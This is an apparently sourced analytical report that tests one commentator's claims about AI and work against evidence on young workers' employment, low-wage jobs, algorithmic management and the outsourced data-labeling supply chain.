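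The Stanford lab found that 43.8% of women in its sample work in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 32.4% of men. Since November 2022, employment in those occupations has shrunk by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% a year for young men. But employment also grew more slowly for young women than for young men in the least exposed occupations, so AI cannot fully explain the gap.

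The sample leaves out many first jobs. ADP's clients in the study are larger than the average American firm, and the sample has too few jobs in retail, hotels and restaurants, where many people start working. The main analysis also excludes part-time workers, though the researchers found similar patterns when they added them. Because the study follows the same firms throughout, it misses jobs at new companies, so a young person who moved from a large firm to a start-up would appear in the payroll records only as a lost job.

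In the ADP data used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. When they compared this result with the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey, they found a gap of only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

Most of the disagreement between the two sources comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, they show similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which explains part of the difference. The payroll results are therefore most convincing for white-collar offices, and the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

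ADP does not allow the Stanford team to publish individual payroll records, so other researchers can't check them. The team does publish results by occupation. ADP also supports the lab financially and can review papers to prevent the release of confidential information.

### Causes other than AI

In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen asked whether AI is causing these changes and answered, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." They tested several alternative explanations.

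Higher interest rates seem to explain little of the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. When the researchers adjusted for this sensitivity, the gap barely changed, from 17.9 points to 17.8. It also kept growing long after rates had peaked. However, the researchers' measure of sensitivity relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the damage higher rates did to office jobs.

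Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The gap remained when the researchers left out computer occupations and, in a separate test, technology firms.

Remote work has more support as an explanation. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), Harvard economist David Deming argued that employers find it harder to train beginners remotely, and that firms hiring remotely can choose experienced people from the whole country. He dates the drop in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT's release. NPR also described a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that attributed the rise in unemployment among young graduates more to remote work than to AI.

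Studies conflict on whether remote work accounts for the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that the link weakened greatly once they accounted for remote work. When the Stanford team repeated their method on the ADP records, AI exposure still had explanatory power but remote work no longer did. Since the method was the same, the difference must come from the data, including how each source defines a junior worker. Until someone explains the difference, neither team can rule out the other's explanation.

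Adjusting for education weakens the Stanford result more than adjusting for any other factor. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and students who were in college during the pandemic may have learned less. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from about 18 points to 9. When the sample starts in 2021, the same adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which the researchers can't distinguish from zero.

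This adjustment may remove too much. If AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, the damage should appear in occupations with many graduates, so subtracting the effect of education would also subtract part of the effect of AI. The researchers present the two numbers as the ends of a range. Which number is more accurate depends on whether something else affected educated workers at the same time.

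Timing is another difficulty. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic because their workers could work from home, and then lost ground. The Stanford team estimates that young workers in the most exposed occupations gained 13 points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020 and later lost 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by about November 2022. The other 17 came afterward, and a return to normal can't explain them.

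But according to the Stanford lab's dashboard, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of adjustments, and earlier declines probably had causes other than AI. The 19% figure is measured from November 2022, so it probably includes some decline that AI didn't cause.

Several groups find that young graduates' job troubles began before ChatGPT. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* traces the decline in graduates' employment advantage back to the 2010s. By its figures, the advantage peaked at 12.1 points in the summer of 2021 and had fallen 0.6 points by the time ChatGPT appeared. It fell another full point in the following year, so AI could have made an existing problem worse. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* also concludes that the timing does not fit AI, and points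 to a long-term change in how many young people without degrees are in the labor force.

Teenagers' summer jobs are a useful comparison because AI can do little of the work of a lifeguard or an ice-cream seller. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) reports that seasonal hiring of teenagers slowed in 2025 even in the sectors AI affects least. A general slowdown in hiring makes a first job harder to find, whether or not AI is involved.

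### Evidence from other data

Lee Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, studied early-career hiring using government employment records. These records cover most employers, unlike a survey, but they identify a worker's industry rather than occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Tucker found fewer young people entering jobs in industries exposed to AI, and that interest rates played only a limited role. Tucker's records also show the trends diverging before ChatGPT's release. They therefore support the direction of the Stanford result but do not establish its cause.

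Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* that AI exposure was linked to falling employment only among younger workers. The main reason was that fewer people were going directly into jobs from outside the workforce, as many students do when they graduate. Layoffs and a lower chance of finding work among the unemployed mattered less. Atkinson and Yamco estimated that the effect on national unemployment had so far been slight.

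Other evidence suggests that AI isn't replacing entry-level workers. University of Chicago economist Anders Humlum told NPR that if it were, the companies using AI most should be hiring fewer beginners. A study by Ramp, a financial technology company, and the research firm Revelio Labs covered more than 21,000 US firms. In the two years after adopting AI, the firms that spent the most on it increased their entry-level staff by 12%. That growth is hard to reconcile with the replacement theory, but fast-growing companies may buy more AI and also hire more people. The study also can't show what happened at competitors that lost business to these firms.

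Employers may also be changing junior jobs instead of cutting them. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analyzed 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify the tasks in each posting and estimate how many AI could speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, the average posting contained less work that AI could speed up. About 52% of the decline came from employers advertising different jobs, and about 39% from rewriting the tasks within similar jobs. The rest came from the two changes happening together.

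Employers changed both which junior jobs they advertised and the tasks those jobs involved, while for senior posts they mostly changed which jobs they advertised. A beginner may therefore find fewer openings, and an "entry-level" job may now require different skills. Job postings are an imperfect guide, though, because they show what employers want, not whom they hire.

### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

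If firms have cut back so sharply on hiring beginners, unemployment among new graduates should have risen. Fairlie and Wu looked for such a rise in CPS data for June to August 2026, among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left school. Graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

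TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports no significant increase in unemployment among recent graduates. The rate was 7.3%, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024. It also did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or people of the same age without degrees. These comparisons help separate the effects of AI from those of a weak economy, which should affect the other groups too.

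The government usually counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but again the summer of 2026 did not stand out. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence linking higher unemployment to remote work.

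Other figures for graduates differ because they are based on different definitions of the group. The New York Fed counts people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree or higher and put their unemployment rate at 5.7% in June 2026, compared with 4.1% for all workers. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) gives 5.6% for early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. So the job market for graduates has worsened since ChatGPT appeared, but Fairlie and Wu found no sign of a sudden break in 2026.

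The payroll and unemployment findings can both be right, because firms can employ fewer junior workers without unemployment rising. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works at a hotel reception desk instead, a software firm has one fewer junior employee, but the graduate is not unemployed. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly over three years. That suggests some graduates are making this kind of switch, though not on a large scale.

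Another graduate might return to school and would then drop out of Fairlie and Wu's sample. This would fit with what Atkinson and Yamco found, that most of the decline came from people outside the workforce not moving into jobs.

The two studies also cover different people. The Stanford team included young workers without degrees, such as many customer service agents, while Fairlie and Wu studied only graduates, across all occupations. A sharp fall in some occupations may not show up in an average across all of them.

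The fall in employment is also small relative to the whole economy. People aged 22 to 25 made up about 7% of employment in the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers amounts to less than half a percent of all jobs in the sample. It would be hard to notice in national statistics even if AI had caused all of it.

The CPS interviews few recent graduates in any month, so a result that is not statistically significant may mean that there was no change or that the sample was too small to detect one. The Stanford team's data cover many more workers, but those workers may not represent the country.

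### Changes since the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which employers used AI widely enough for its effect on graduates to be detectable. They quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. If he was right, AI had little to do with the losses of 2023 and 2024, except where employers cut hiring because of what they expected it to do soon. Most of the available data would also come from before AI could do those jobs.

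The Stanford payroll data end in June 2026, and Fairlie and Wu's survey data end in August. Developers have released considerably stronger models since then, so a finding of no effect in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence about the class of 2027. The Stanford gap had also been widening for at least a year when the revision appeared.

In October, Anthropic reported tentative evidence of slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). US employers had added only 29,000 jobs in September, so beginners would have had trouble finding work anyway. Anthropic sells AI and supplies the usage data that the Stanford team relies on, so its finding is not fully independent of theirs.

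Brynjolfsson, Deming and Humlum disagree about what AI has done to young workers so far. But in July 2026 all three signed an open letter warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and might displace workers on a large scale.

Fabre's sentence is defensible if "most impacted" means that the clearest signs of harm so far are among young people in occupations exposed to AI. But readers could also take it to mean that AI has put young Americans in general out of work, which the evidence doesn't show. Writing that firms "appear to be hiring fewer young people in jobs AI can do" would have avoided that reading.

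### What young people fear

Fabre relies on the Harvard and Quinnipiac polls for his claim that young people are the most anxious about AI. The Harvard poll included only young Americans, so it can describe their worries but can't show that they are more anxious than older people.

That comparison has to come from Quinnipiac. According to the headline Fabre cites, seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs, and Generation Z, the youngest adults, are the most pessimistic. This partly supports him, but expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country is different from being anxious about one's own. A young nurse, for example, may expect heavy job losses nationally and still feel secure in their own job.

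In a 2026 survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their fields, according to NPR. One graduate NPR interviewed, Irene Chang, finished an engineering degree at Georgia Tech in May. By August she had sent about 450 applications and had about 19 interviews, but no offers. She thought AI could do many entry-level tasks very efficiently.

Job seekers know that employers have turned them down, but they rarely learn why. Chang may have lost out to AI, an experienced remote applicant or a general hiring freeze. AI can also make a job search worse without replacing anyone, for instance if it leads employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling, or if automated hiring tools reject applicants. Fabre is right to ask the Church to listen to young people. Surveys of them are good evidence of how hard the search has become, but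 economists can't use them to work out how many jobs AI has taken.

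## Low-wage workers: insecure jobs and management by software

None of the research behind Fabre's figures on low-wage work, Black unemployment and the cost of children measured the effects of AI. But AI affects low-wage workers in two main ways. Language models can do part of the work of clerks, receptionists and customer service agents. Employers also use software to hire, schedule, monitor, pay and discipline people whose work AI cannot do, such as cleaners and warehouse workers.

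### The figures at their sources

Fabre writes that roughly a quarter of the labor force are low-wage workers. *Employment stability and security of low-wage workers in the United States* (Despard, Zhang and Roll, 2026) gives the same share for workers who make $35,000 a year or less. Nearly half of these workers are between 35 and 64, and 40% are caring for children at home.

Despard and colleagues' own survey covered a slightly different group, workers earning less than 250% of the federal poverty line. That line rises with household size, so a parent of three can earn well over $35,000 and still qualify. Fabre writes that 72% of the low-wage quarter lack stable and secure jobs, but the two figures may not describe exactly the same people.

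The 72% figure is consistent with other accounts of the research. *When every dollar counts* (Miller, Piazza and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve report, cites the same team's finding that "just over a quarter" of workers in the team's surveys had stable and secure jobs. *Precarious Employment and Mental Health Among Lower-Wage Workers in the U.S.* (Despard, Roll and Nixon, 2026), a related study, describes work as increasingly "uncertain, unstable, and insecure". These words cover different problems. A cashier in a job that is likely to last may have hours that change every week, while a temporary office worker may have regular hours until the contract ends.

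Poor job quality extends well beyond low-wage work. JFF's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) classifies 6 in 10 American workers as lacking a "quality job", and Generation Z does worse than average. The study's standard includes pay, safety, respect, chances to learn and some control over one's time. This is broader than stability and security, so the gap between 60% and 72% does not measure how much worse off low-wage workers are.

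Fabre relies on WorkRise's *Segregation in the Low-Wage Workforce* (2024) for the claim that more than half of low-wage workers are people of color. Its threshold for low-wage work is two-thirds of the median hourly wage, which came to $16.02 in 2023. About 23.5 million people, or one in five workers, earned less than that. People of color made up 20% of low-wage workers in 1971 and more than half in 2023. White workers are 57% of the labor force but 46% of low-wage workers.

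Hourly and yearly thresholds count different people as low-wage. A nurse who works 15 hours a week at $40 an hour makes $31,200 a year and is low-wage only by the yearly measure. Someone who works 50 hours a week at $14 an hour makes more than $35,000 a year and is low-wage only by the hourly one. A small change in the threshold can also reclassify many care workers. WorkRise puts the median wage of nursing, psychiatric and home health aides at $17.40 an hour, just above its threshold, so more than half of them fall outside its definition.

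The WorkRise researchers, Odumosu and Kroeger, included only people aged 25 to 54, so Fabre's figure on race leaves out workers under 25, although young people are one of the statement's two main concerns.

Black unemployment was high when Fabre wrote. The Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies (2026), the research group that Fabre cites, reported a rate of 7.3% for April. In June, the rate was 6.6% for Black workers and 3.6% for white workers, according to Amsterdam News' *Black workers face tough labor market amidst steady job report* (2026). Cantrell Dumas of the Joint Center said the labor market was flat.

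The gap is old, and the rate was not rising that summer. The Economic Policy Institute's *A more comprehensive look at unemployment rates* (2026) puts July unemployment among people aged 20 and over at 6.2% for Black men and 5.4% for Black women, compared with averages of 6.4% and 6.2% for May to July of the previous year. These figures support Fabre's words "remains high", but they show no increase that AI might explain.

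Fabre's last figure comes from American Family Survey's *The Cost of Raising Kids* (2025), which reports on an August 2025 poll of 3,000 people. In the poll, 71% disagreed that the cost of raising children is "affordable for most people".

The one-year rise was the largest since the survey began in 2015. The question covers other people's finances as well as the respondent's own, and the answers barely vary with income. In households making less than $40,000, 70% of people disagreed, compared with 74% in households making more than $80,000. The figure therefore measures a widespread opinion about the cost of living rather than hardship among low-wage workers.

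Another poll result fits Fabre's concern for the young better. Half of the youngest adults cited lack of money as a reason for limiting the number of children they had or planned to have, compared with 31% of the oldest.

### Where language models affect low-wage work

Language models mainly affect office work, so low-wage workers are less exposed to them on average than better-paid workers. Kneebone and Holmes (2025) studied this exposure with 2023 census data in *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They used a measure that rates how likely AI is to help with or replace each of 41 work activities, such as processing information. It then ranks occupations by how important the activities most open to AI are to each job. They called the top quarter of occupations "highly exposed".

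They counted workers as lower-income if their household income was below 80% of the local median, so a low-paid receptionist married to an engineer would probably not count. By this definition there were 48.9 million lower-income workers, 28% of the workforce. Slightly more than 6 million of the 30.6 million workers in highly exposed jobs were lower-income. About one in eight lower-income workers had a highly exposed job, compared with about one in five other workers.

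Half of the highly exposed lower-income workers had office and administrative jobs, mostly as secretaries, receptionists and clerks, compared with a third of all highly exposed workers. Such office jobs are often the better ones open to people in poorer households. Highly exposed lower-income workers, 62% of whom were women, had a median yearly income of $28,000, compared with $23,000 for all lower-income workers. If AI removes clerical jobs, it could close off a common way out of worse-paid work.

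In 2025 Kneebone and Holmes held seven discussion sessions with 57 people from businesses, colleges, charities and job-training organizations. Some employers had already postponed hiring to see whether current staff could manage with AI, and some had eliminated positions. Others used AI for repetitive paperwork and gave the employees who had done it different tasks. The sessions show how employers make such decisions but not how common the decisions are.

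National figures show no larger rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* divides the workforce into fifths by exposure and finds that, since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points in the least exposed. These averages cover workers at all pay levels, so they could hide job losses among receptionists or file clerks.

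Customer service differs from other clerical work because AI can take part in the conversation. A company can have a chatbot answer simple questions, give its human agents an AI assistant, or do both. In the call-center study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, novice and less skilled agents with an assistant resolved 30% more issues per hour, according to SIEPR. The Stanford payroll study suggests, however, that such gains need not lead to more openings for beginners.

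Food service, cleaning, personal care and warehousing involve much more physical work. A language model can write a cleaning checklist or a patient note, but it cannot mop a floor or help someone out of bed. Several of these occupations also have the highest shares of low-paid workers. According to WorkRise, 62.5% of food preparation and serving workers earned less than $16.02 an hour in 2023, as did about half of workers in personal care and in building and grounds maintenance.

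Low exposure to language models does not make these jobs safe. Kneebone and Holmes did not consider AI combined with advanced robots. Miller and colleagues list automation among the risks that lower-wage service workers face, along with volatile schedules and slow wage growth. Automation includes ordering kiosks and self-checkout machines, which do not need a language model. Clerks who lose their jobs may also apply for work in shops, restaurants and care homes, increasing competition there. The Stanford payroll study provides little evidence about these jobs because it has limited coverage of retail and food service.

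### How common management by software is

Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, notes that workers already feel AI's influence more directly through algorithmic management, although public debate often focuses on whole occupations.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a 2025 paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Researchers asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with 40% in Japan and an average of 79% across the four European countries.

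American firms also use more of these tools. More than three-quarters of US managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses. European firms more often use software to give instructions or record working time than to evaluate people, while American firms commonly use it for all three.

The OECD's 90% figure includes firms whose software has no AI, and even firms whose tools collect data on workers without processing it. A firm could qualify by using a digital time clock, so the figure does not mean that AI manages nine in ten American workers. The survey also covers many kinds of firms, so it does not show how much more often low-wage workers face these tools than lawyers or engineers do.

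The table sets out how the main kinds of tool work.

| Use | Data that go in | What the software does | A common way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Test answers, résumés, interviews, records of past hires | Scores, ranks or rejects applicants | Repeats a pattern that disadvantages a group |
| Scheduling | Expected sales, staff availability, labor budget | Assigns shifts and tasks | Makes workers bear the cost of a bad forecast |
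| Monitoring | Scans, location, speed, recorded calls | Measures pace and flags gaps | Treats unrecorded work as idle time |
| Pay-setting | Demand, distance, number of workers available | Prices a task or offers a bonus | Makes income hard to predict or check |
| Discipline | Scores, customer ratings, missed targets | Recommends or issues a penalty | Blames workers for events they don't control |

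### Automated hiring

Employers filling low-wage jobs often receive many applications from people with short or similar work histories, so they look for other ways to rank applicants. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) examines a hiring platform in Mexico whose clients recruit warehouse workers, truck drivers and shop staff. Applicants take a psychometric test of their traits and abilities. The platform trains a separate model for each firm on earlier applicants' records to predict who will leave within 90 days. The data contain no work histories.

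A model of this kind can predict which workers will leave without identifying the reason. If a warehouse changes its shifts at short notice and parents of young children keep quitting, the model may give low scores to applicants whose answers resemble theirs. Turnover would then fall, and the employer would have less reason to fix the schedule. Rejected applicants would know only that they had taken a test and been turned down.

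Another danger is that many employers buy hiring software from the same few vendors. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications by 3 million people, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model scored their play. The applications went to 156 employers in 11 sectors, according to HR Dive.

The researchers looked for adverse impact, a legal term for when a selection method passes one group at a much lower rate than another. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies commonly treat a ratio of pass rates below 0.8 as a warning sign. If 50% of white applicants pass a test and 38% of Black applicants do, the ratio is 0.76.

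*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions. Those positions attracted a disproportionate number of Black applicants and received 25.87% of all applications from Black people. The corresponding share for Asian applicants was 14.74%. The adverse impact occurred even though the games did not explicitly use demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

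An audit that combines all positions can miss such problems. Suppose a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs. For the office job, 30 Black and 40 white applicants pass, and for the warehouse job, 60 Black and 50 white applicants do. In total, 90 people from each group pass, but the office test fails the four-fifths rule. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes a similar problem in a public employment service, where an audit of about 497,000 records found that equal results overall concealed differences by salary, age and combinations of traits.

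The pymetrics data run from December 2018 to December 2022 (Curry, 2026, *Stanford Study*), so they predate current language models. They show that removing race from a hiring tool's inputs is not enough to make the tool fair, but they do not show whether human recruiters would have treated Black applicants better.

### A hiring tool that helped applicants

A large experiment shows that automation can also help people get low-paid jobs. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The jobs paid between $280 and $435 a month, according to *Study shows AI agent interviewers improve hiring retention in customer service jobs*. The firm received 70,884 applications. The researchers randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to a human interviewer, an AI voice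 agent or a choice between the two.

The AI told applicants it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. All applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed each applicant's interview and test and decided whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, an increase of 12%. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Most of those differences came from the extra offers. Among people who had accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later.

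The recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Jabarian and Henkel found that its interviews covered more topics on average and drew out more of the information recruiters use. The share of surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30%. In a 2026 revision, they also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

Among applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI. They had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person. Convenience may have been one reason, since applicants could book an AI interview sooner, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review an AI interview.

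The experiment covered one recruitment firm, one country and one kind of job. After it ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG and a new five-year research partnership with the firm. The design is still strong, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed in other ways. But the AI conducted interviews and a person made each decision, so the results are not evidence for tools that reject people automatically.

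The interview format also affects whether applicants continue. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 US applicants for technology jobs to different interview formats. Requiring applicants to record answers for later review cut the share who continued their applications by 45 percentage points compared with requiring no interview. A live online interview with a person cut it by 17 points. Women were less likely than men to complete the recorded interviews.

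Once people had recorded their answers, however, AI scored women and underrepresented racial minorities higher than human evaluators did. The share of women on a shortlist based on the AI scores would have been over 10 percentage points higher. The AI scores also predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as the human scores. These were technology jobs, so the results may not apply to supermarket or warehouse jobs. But they suggest that an employer can lose applicants because of an unpleasant format even if its scoring is fairer than a recruiter's.

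### Schedules

Scheduling software typically forecasts how many customers will come, calculates how many hours of labor they will require and assigns those hours to staff. Managers can set it to minimize labor costs alone or to also limit changes to each worker's weekly schedule.

When the forecast is wrong, either the worker or the employer loses money. If a café cuts a six-hour shift to four because rain keeps customers away, a worker paid $15 an hour loses $30 and may already have paid for a bus ticket and childcare. The café could instead pay for the whole shift and earn less that day.

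In the United States, 62% of workers lack a stable, predictable schedule over which they have some control, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Study shows less than half of U.S. workers have a quality job*. Miller and colleagues cite research in which almost a third of low-income households said their income varied from month to month, compared with about a quarter of higher-income households. They also cite a survey of more than 2,500 workers in retail, food service and hospitality, who wanted stability more than a chance to move up.

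These surveys do not separate the effects of software from those of managers' decisions. Managers wrote unpredictable schedules on paper long before AI. Software makes it easier to revise a schedule every few hours, but managers could just as easily use it to match shifts to the times when people say they can work.

### Pay on delivery apps

On a delivery or ride app, software can set pay for each task separately. The pay may depend on the distance, the time of day, the number of orders and the number of workers nearby. The worker must decide whether to accept an offer, usually without knowing what the app has offered anyone else.

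*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) draws on interviews about app-based work in India, where algorithms distribute orders and determine pay. Companies offer targeted bonuses to bring workers online during busy hours and festivals. One interviewee said experienced workers often complained that new recruits received more orders and better pay. A company might favor newcomers to persuade them to stay, but workers would then earn less as they gained experience.

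The interviews also show that the apps make it easier to find work, because people can sign up without knowing an employer or passing a job interview. But workers have much less information than the company, so they find it hard to tell whether a bad week came from low demand, their own choices or a change in the software.

Interviews in one country cannot show how often app companies treat similar workers differently, or what US drivers earn. To test for unequal pay, researchers would need records of offers made to many workers at the same time and place.

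Pay by the task also fits poorly with the Catholic idea of a just wage. Leo XIII judged a wage by whether it could support the worker, but an app prices each delivery separately. A driver could accept a hundred offers that each seemed reasonable and still not earn enough to live on that month, particularly after paying for fuel and waiting unpaid between orders.

### Monitoring and discipline

Among ordinary workplaces, warehouses and call centers are probably where software monitors people most closely, according to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), which examines workers' experiences in Amazon's warehouses. A warehouse worker's handheld scanner can record each item they handle, and software can then compare their speed and the time between scans with a target.

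The scan record leaves out much of what workers do between scans. Someone who clears a blocked aisle, helps a new colleague or takes care with a heavy box can look slow. Workers who know this have a reason to avoid useful tasks that don't count. In a call center, software may measure the length and tone of calls, which can penalize an agent who spends extra time with a confused customer.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* reviews research showing that managers also use scores as grounds for penalties or dismissal. That research finds that such monitoring works especially well on people who are not used to stable employment and have few other job options. Many low-wage workers lack the savings or other job offer they would need to quit over an unreasonable target, so the same software gives an employer more power over them than over workers who can leave.

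Fast targets could also injure people by leaving less time to lift safely or rest. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who used these tools reported inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health. Managers have little reason to criticize their own firms, which gives the figure some weight, but it does not measure injuries. Warehouse work involves heavy lifting with or without software, so a good test would compare injury rates at similar sites before and after a change in monitoring.

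Monitoring can also protect workers. The OECD's list includes tools that check for fatigue and track health and safety. Some studies have found that women doing app-based work feel safer when the app tracks their trips.

Firms are more cautious about using software to punish workers than to reward them. Across the six countries, the OECD found that 14% of firms used it to sanction poor performance and 23% to reward good performance. Among managers using the tools, the most common complaint, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, while 27% said the software's logic was hard to follow. If a supervisor cannot explain a warning, the worker who receives it has little chance of correcting the error behind it.

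About 60% of managers also said the tools improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and autonomy. US managers commonly believe the software reduces bias, while managers in Europe and Japan more often see no effect or an increase. The survey recorded only opinions and did not measure the software's actual effect on bias.

### De-skilling, surveillance and lost agency

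Surveillance is the best supported of the three charges that Fabre repeats from the encyclical. American firms commonly use software to monitor and evaluate workers, and much of the monitoring concerns the pace and detail of their work. Leo XIV's warning is about AI, but many of these tools are simpler, so a rule limited to AI would leave much workplace surveillance untouched.

Many US workers have some freedom in how they do their jobs but little say over the terms. In the survey that the Upjohn Institute describes, 71% said they were free to decide how to do their tasks, but 55% reported limited input on decisions about new technology, and 48% said they had too little say over their working conditions. The survey covers all workers, so the 71% may be a poor guide to warehouses where a scanner directs each step.

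Agency also depends on how an employer introduces a tool. Jabarian and Henkel gave some applicants a choice of interviewer, and most welcomed the AI, but a warehouse worker rarely gets to choose whether to carry a scanner. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* notes that outside app-based work, most of these systems support employees' decisions instead of replacing them, and it cites Kusk and Bossen's description of a "lenient" form of algorithmic management.

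De-skilling has the weakest support so far. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers reported a greater need for analytical skills in their own work, and only 3% reported a smaller one. But the survey did not ask the workers below them, who might be losing skilled work while managers gain it. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, AI took over interviewing, a skilled part of a recruiter's job, and left the hiring decision to the recruiter. The researchers did not measure whether recruiters became worse at interviewing.

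The call-center study further complicates the charge of de-skilling, because the AI assistant made novices more capable. But if a newcomer with an assistant can do nearly as well as someone with years of practice, employers have less reason to pay more for experience. Low-wage workers could then find it easier to get customer service jobs but harder to earn more by staying in them.

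## The people who label data and moderate content for AI

Fabre writes that AI relies on low-wage workers who are "often hidden" and caught in an exploitative supply chain. That still describes many of the people who rate chatbot answers or review disturbing posts. It is less true of the lawyers, doctors and other specialists whom AI companies now recruit at much higher hourly rates, although their work is also insecure.

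Fabre's notes on this passage list five paragraphs of the encyclical but not no. 173, where Leo XIV discusses these workers. That paragraph also covers mining, which Fabre does not mention. Walk Free (2026), which campaigns against modern slavery, includes mining, electronics manufacturing, data annotation and content moderation in the AI supply chain. It warns that many of these sectors already have an elevated risk of forced labor.

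### One task, from Google to the rater

Annotators must sort and label thousands of examples before a model can learn to write an autopsy report, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones raters prefer. Moderators remove violent or abusive posts from social media, and some of what remains later becomes training data.

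The Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, studied this work with the advocacy group TechEquity. From the accounts in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a typical rating task passes through these hands:

1. Google needs people to check its AI's answers and hires GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi.
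2. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms.
3. A rater at one of these firms opens the task at home, checks the facts in the answer and scores it, sometimes with only five minutes to finish.
4. The score goes back up the chain to Google.

Raters doing the same job can have different benefits depending on which firm employs them. The staffing firms often give temporary workers no paid holidays or vacation, and they give independent contractors no paid time off, even for illness. Raters don't learn what the client pays for their work, so they can't tell how much each firm keeps.

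Responsibility is just as hard to trace. When data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied employing them and pointed to the vendors, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research group SOMO. But a single client sometimes provides between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue, so the vendor can't easily refuse a lower price or a tighter deadline. One rater told the union's researchers that a manager had warned staff to work faster because the company had not yet secured the project.

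Workers can get too little information about their tasks and too little chance to give feedback. Only 14% of the workers in the union's survey said their employer had made its performance standards completely clear. One worker had labeled satellite images without knowing what the client would use them for. Others were frustrated that they could not give detailed feedback that might have improved the AI.

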